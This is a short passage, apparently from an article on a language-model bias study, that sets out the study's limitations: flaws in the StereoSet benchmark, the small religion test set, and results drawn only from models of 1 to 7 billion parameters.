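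Critics have found errors in StereoSet's sentences and questioned whether all its stereotypes reflect harmful bias. The religion test has only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by more than a point, which may partly explain why religion showed some of the largest spillovers. The models tested had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so the size of the damage may be quite different in the much larger models now in use.
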